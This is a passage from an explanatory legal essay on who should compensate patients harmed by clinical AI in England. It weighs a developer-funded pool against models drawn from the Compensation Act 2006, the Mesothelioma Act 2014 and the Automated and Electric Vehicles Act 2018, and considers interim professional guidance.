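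They were right about the courts, because a judge decides a dispute between the parties and cannot make an industry set up an insurance fund. But hospitals and developers could create a pool by contract, without an Act of Parliament. The NHS buys on a large scale and could refuse to buy from developers that would not join. Legislation would be needed to compel developers who could find other customers, and to give patients a right to claim that did not depend on those contracts.

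The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was more confident in existing law, concluding in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the Taskforce expects courts to adapt existing doctrines incrementally, by analogy.

The disagreement is partly about what the law is for. The Taskforce asked whether people harmed by AI have remedies, while Fotheringham and Smith also cared about who pays for those remedies. A patient who recovers full damages from an NHS trust has an adequate remedy, even if the developer pays nothing and the doctor takes the blame.

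### Two statutes as models

Fotheringham and Smith gave two examples of schemes that Parliament had created: section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 and section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Neither scheme is a pool, and they did not explain how either would apply to medicine.

Section 3 is about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, often decades after exposure. A worker exposed by several employers usually can't prove which of them caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed such workers to sue any employer that had wrongfully increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk. Workers therefore lost part of their compensation if one of their employers had gone out of business, and Parliament reversed the result within months.

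Under section 3, each responsible employer is liable for the whole loss but can claim contributions from the others, normally according to how long each exposed the worker. As in a pool, the victim receives full compensation first and the defendants divide the cost later. Unlike a pool, however, there is no fund that employers pay into, and if the other employers are insolvent and uninsured, the remaining one may have to bear the entire cost.

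Section 3 also applies only to employers that were at fault. In the earlier warfarin overdose example, a similar rule would let the patient claim all £400,000 from the developer, but only after proving that the developer had acted wrongfully, which Smith and Fotheringham thought patients would find difficult. The asbestos rule solves a different problem, in which there are several wrongdoers and nobody can tell whose asbestos did the damage.

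The Mesothelioma Act 2014 provides something closer to a pool. Insurers pay a levy that funds compensation for people who cannot trace the negligent employer or its insurer. A levy on developers of clinical AI systems could work similarly, but Parliament would have to drop the negligence requirement to help patients whom nobody had treated carelessly.

The 2018 Act is a better model for those patients. Under section 2, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover its money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

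With a similar rule for clinical AI, the warfarin patient would receive £400,000 without a dispute about the doctor's conduct. But a vehicle's owner normally pays for the insurance, so in medicine the hospital would pay, or in practice the NHS indemnity scheme, whereas in a real pool the developer would contribute from the start. The insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer only if the manufacturer is liable under the ordinary law. If standalone software is not a product and developers owe patients no duty of care, the NHS would pay the patient sooner but still have nobody to recover the money from.

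Another difference is that section 2 applies when the vehicle is driving itself, whereas a clinical AI system makes a recommendation and a clinician decides. Such a system is more like a car that warns its driver to brake, and ordinary negligence law still covers drivers of those cars. Parliament would have to define when the software had contributed enough to an injury for the insurer to pay. If the doctor would have prescribed the same dose without the software, it is hard to see why an AI scheme should cover the harm.

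The 2018 Act is the more useful starting point of the two because it removes the need to prove fault. To achieve what Smith and Fotheringham wanted, Parliament would also have to require developers to contribute, or at least make them liable for defective software. The Law Commission's proposals could provide for that liability.

### Guidance in the meantime

Fotheringham and Smith wanted professional guidance to reassure clinicians, until Parliament acts, that they would be unlikely to breach their duty of care if they followed the appropriate standards. Guidance can provide some of this reassurance under the Bolam test because it is evidence of what responsible doctors accept.

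In June 2026 a health department spokesperson told Pulse (2026), a magazine for GPs, that the department would review Medical Protection's recommendations and that NHS Resolution was drafting guidance on AI liability. The department did not commit to legislation. Medical Protection reported the same month that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, was reviewing the regulation of AI in healthcare. The agency had asked for views on how manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians should divide responsibility and liability.

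Guidance is quicker to produce than an Act, but on its own it may leave some patients worse off. Clearer guidance on when clinicians may rely on an AI system makes it harder for a patient to win a negligence claim against a clinician who followed it. Under the present law, the patient may have no claim against the developer either.
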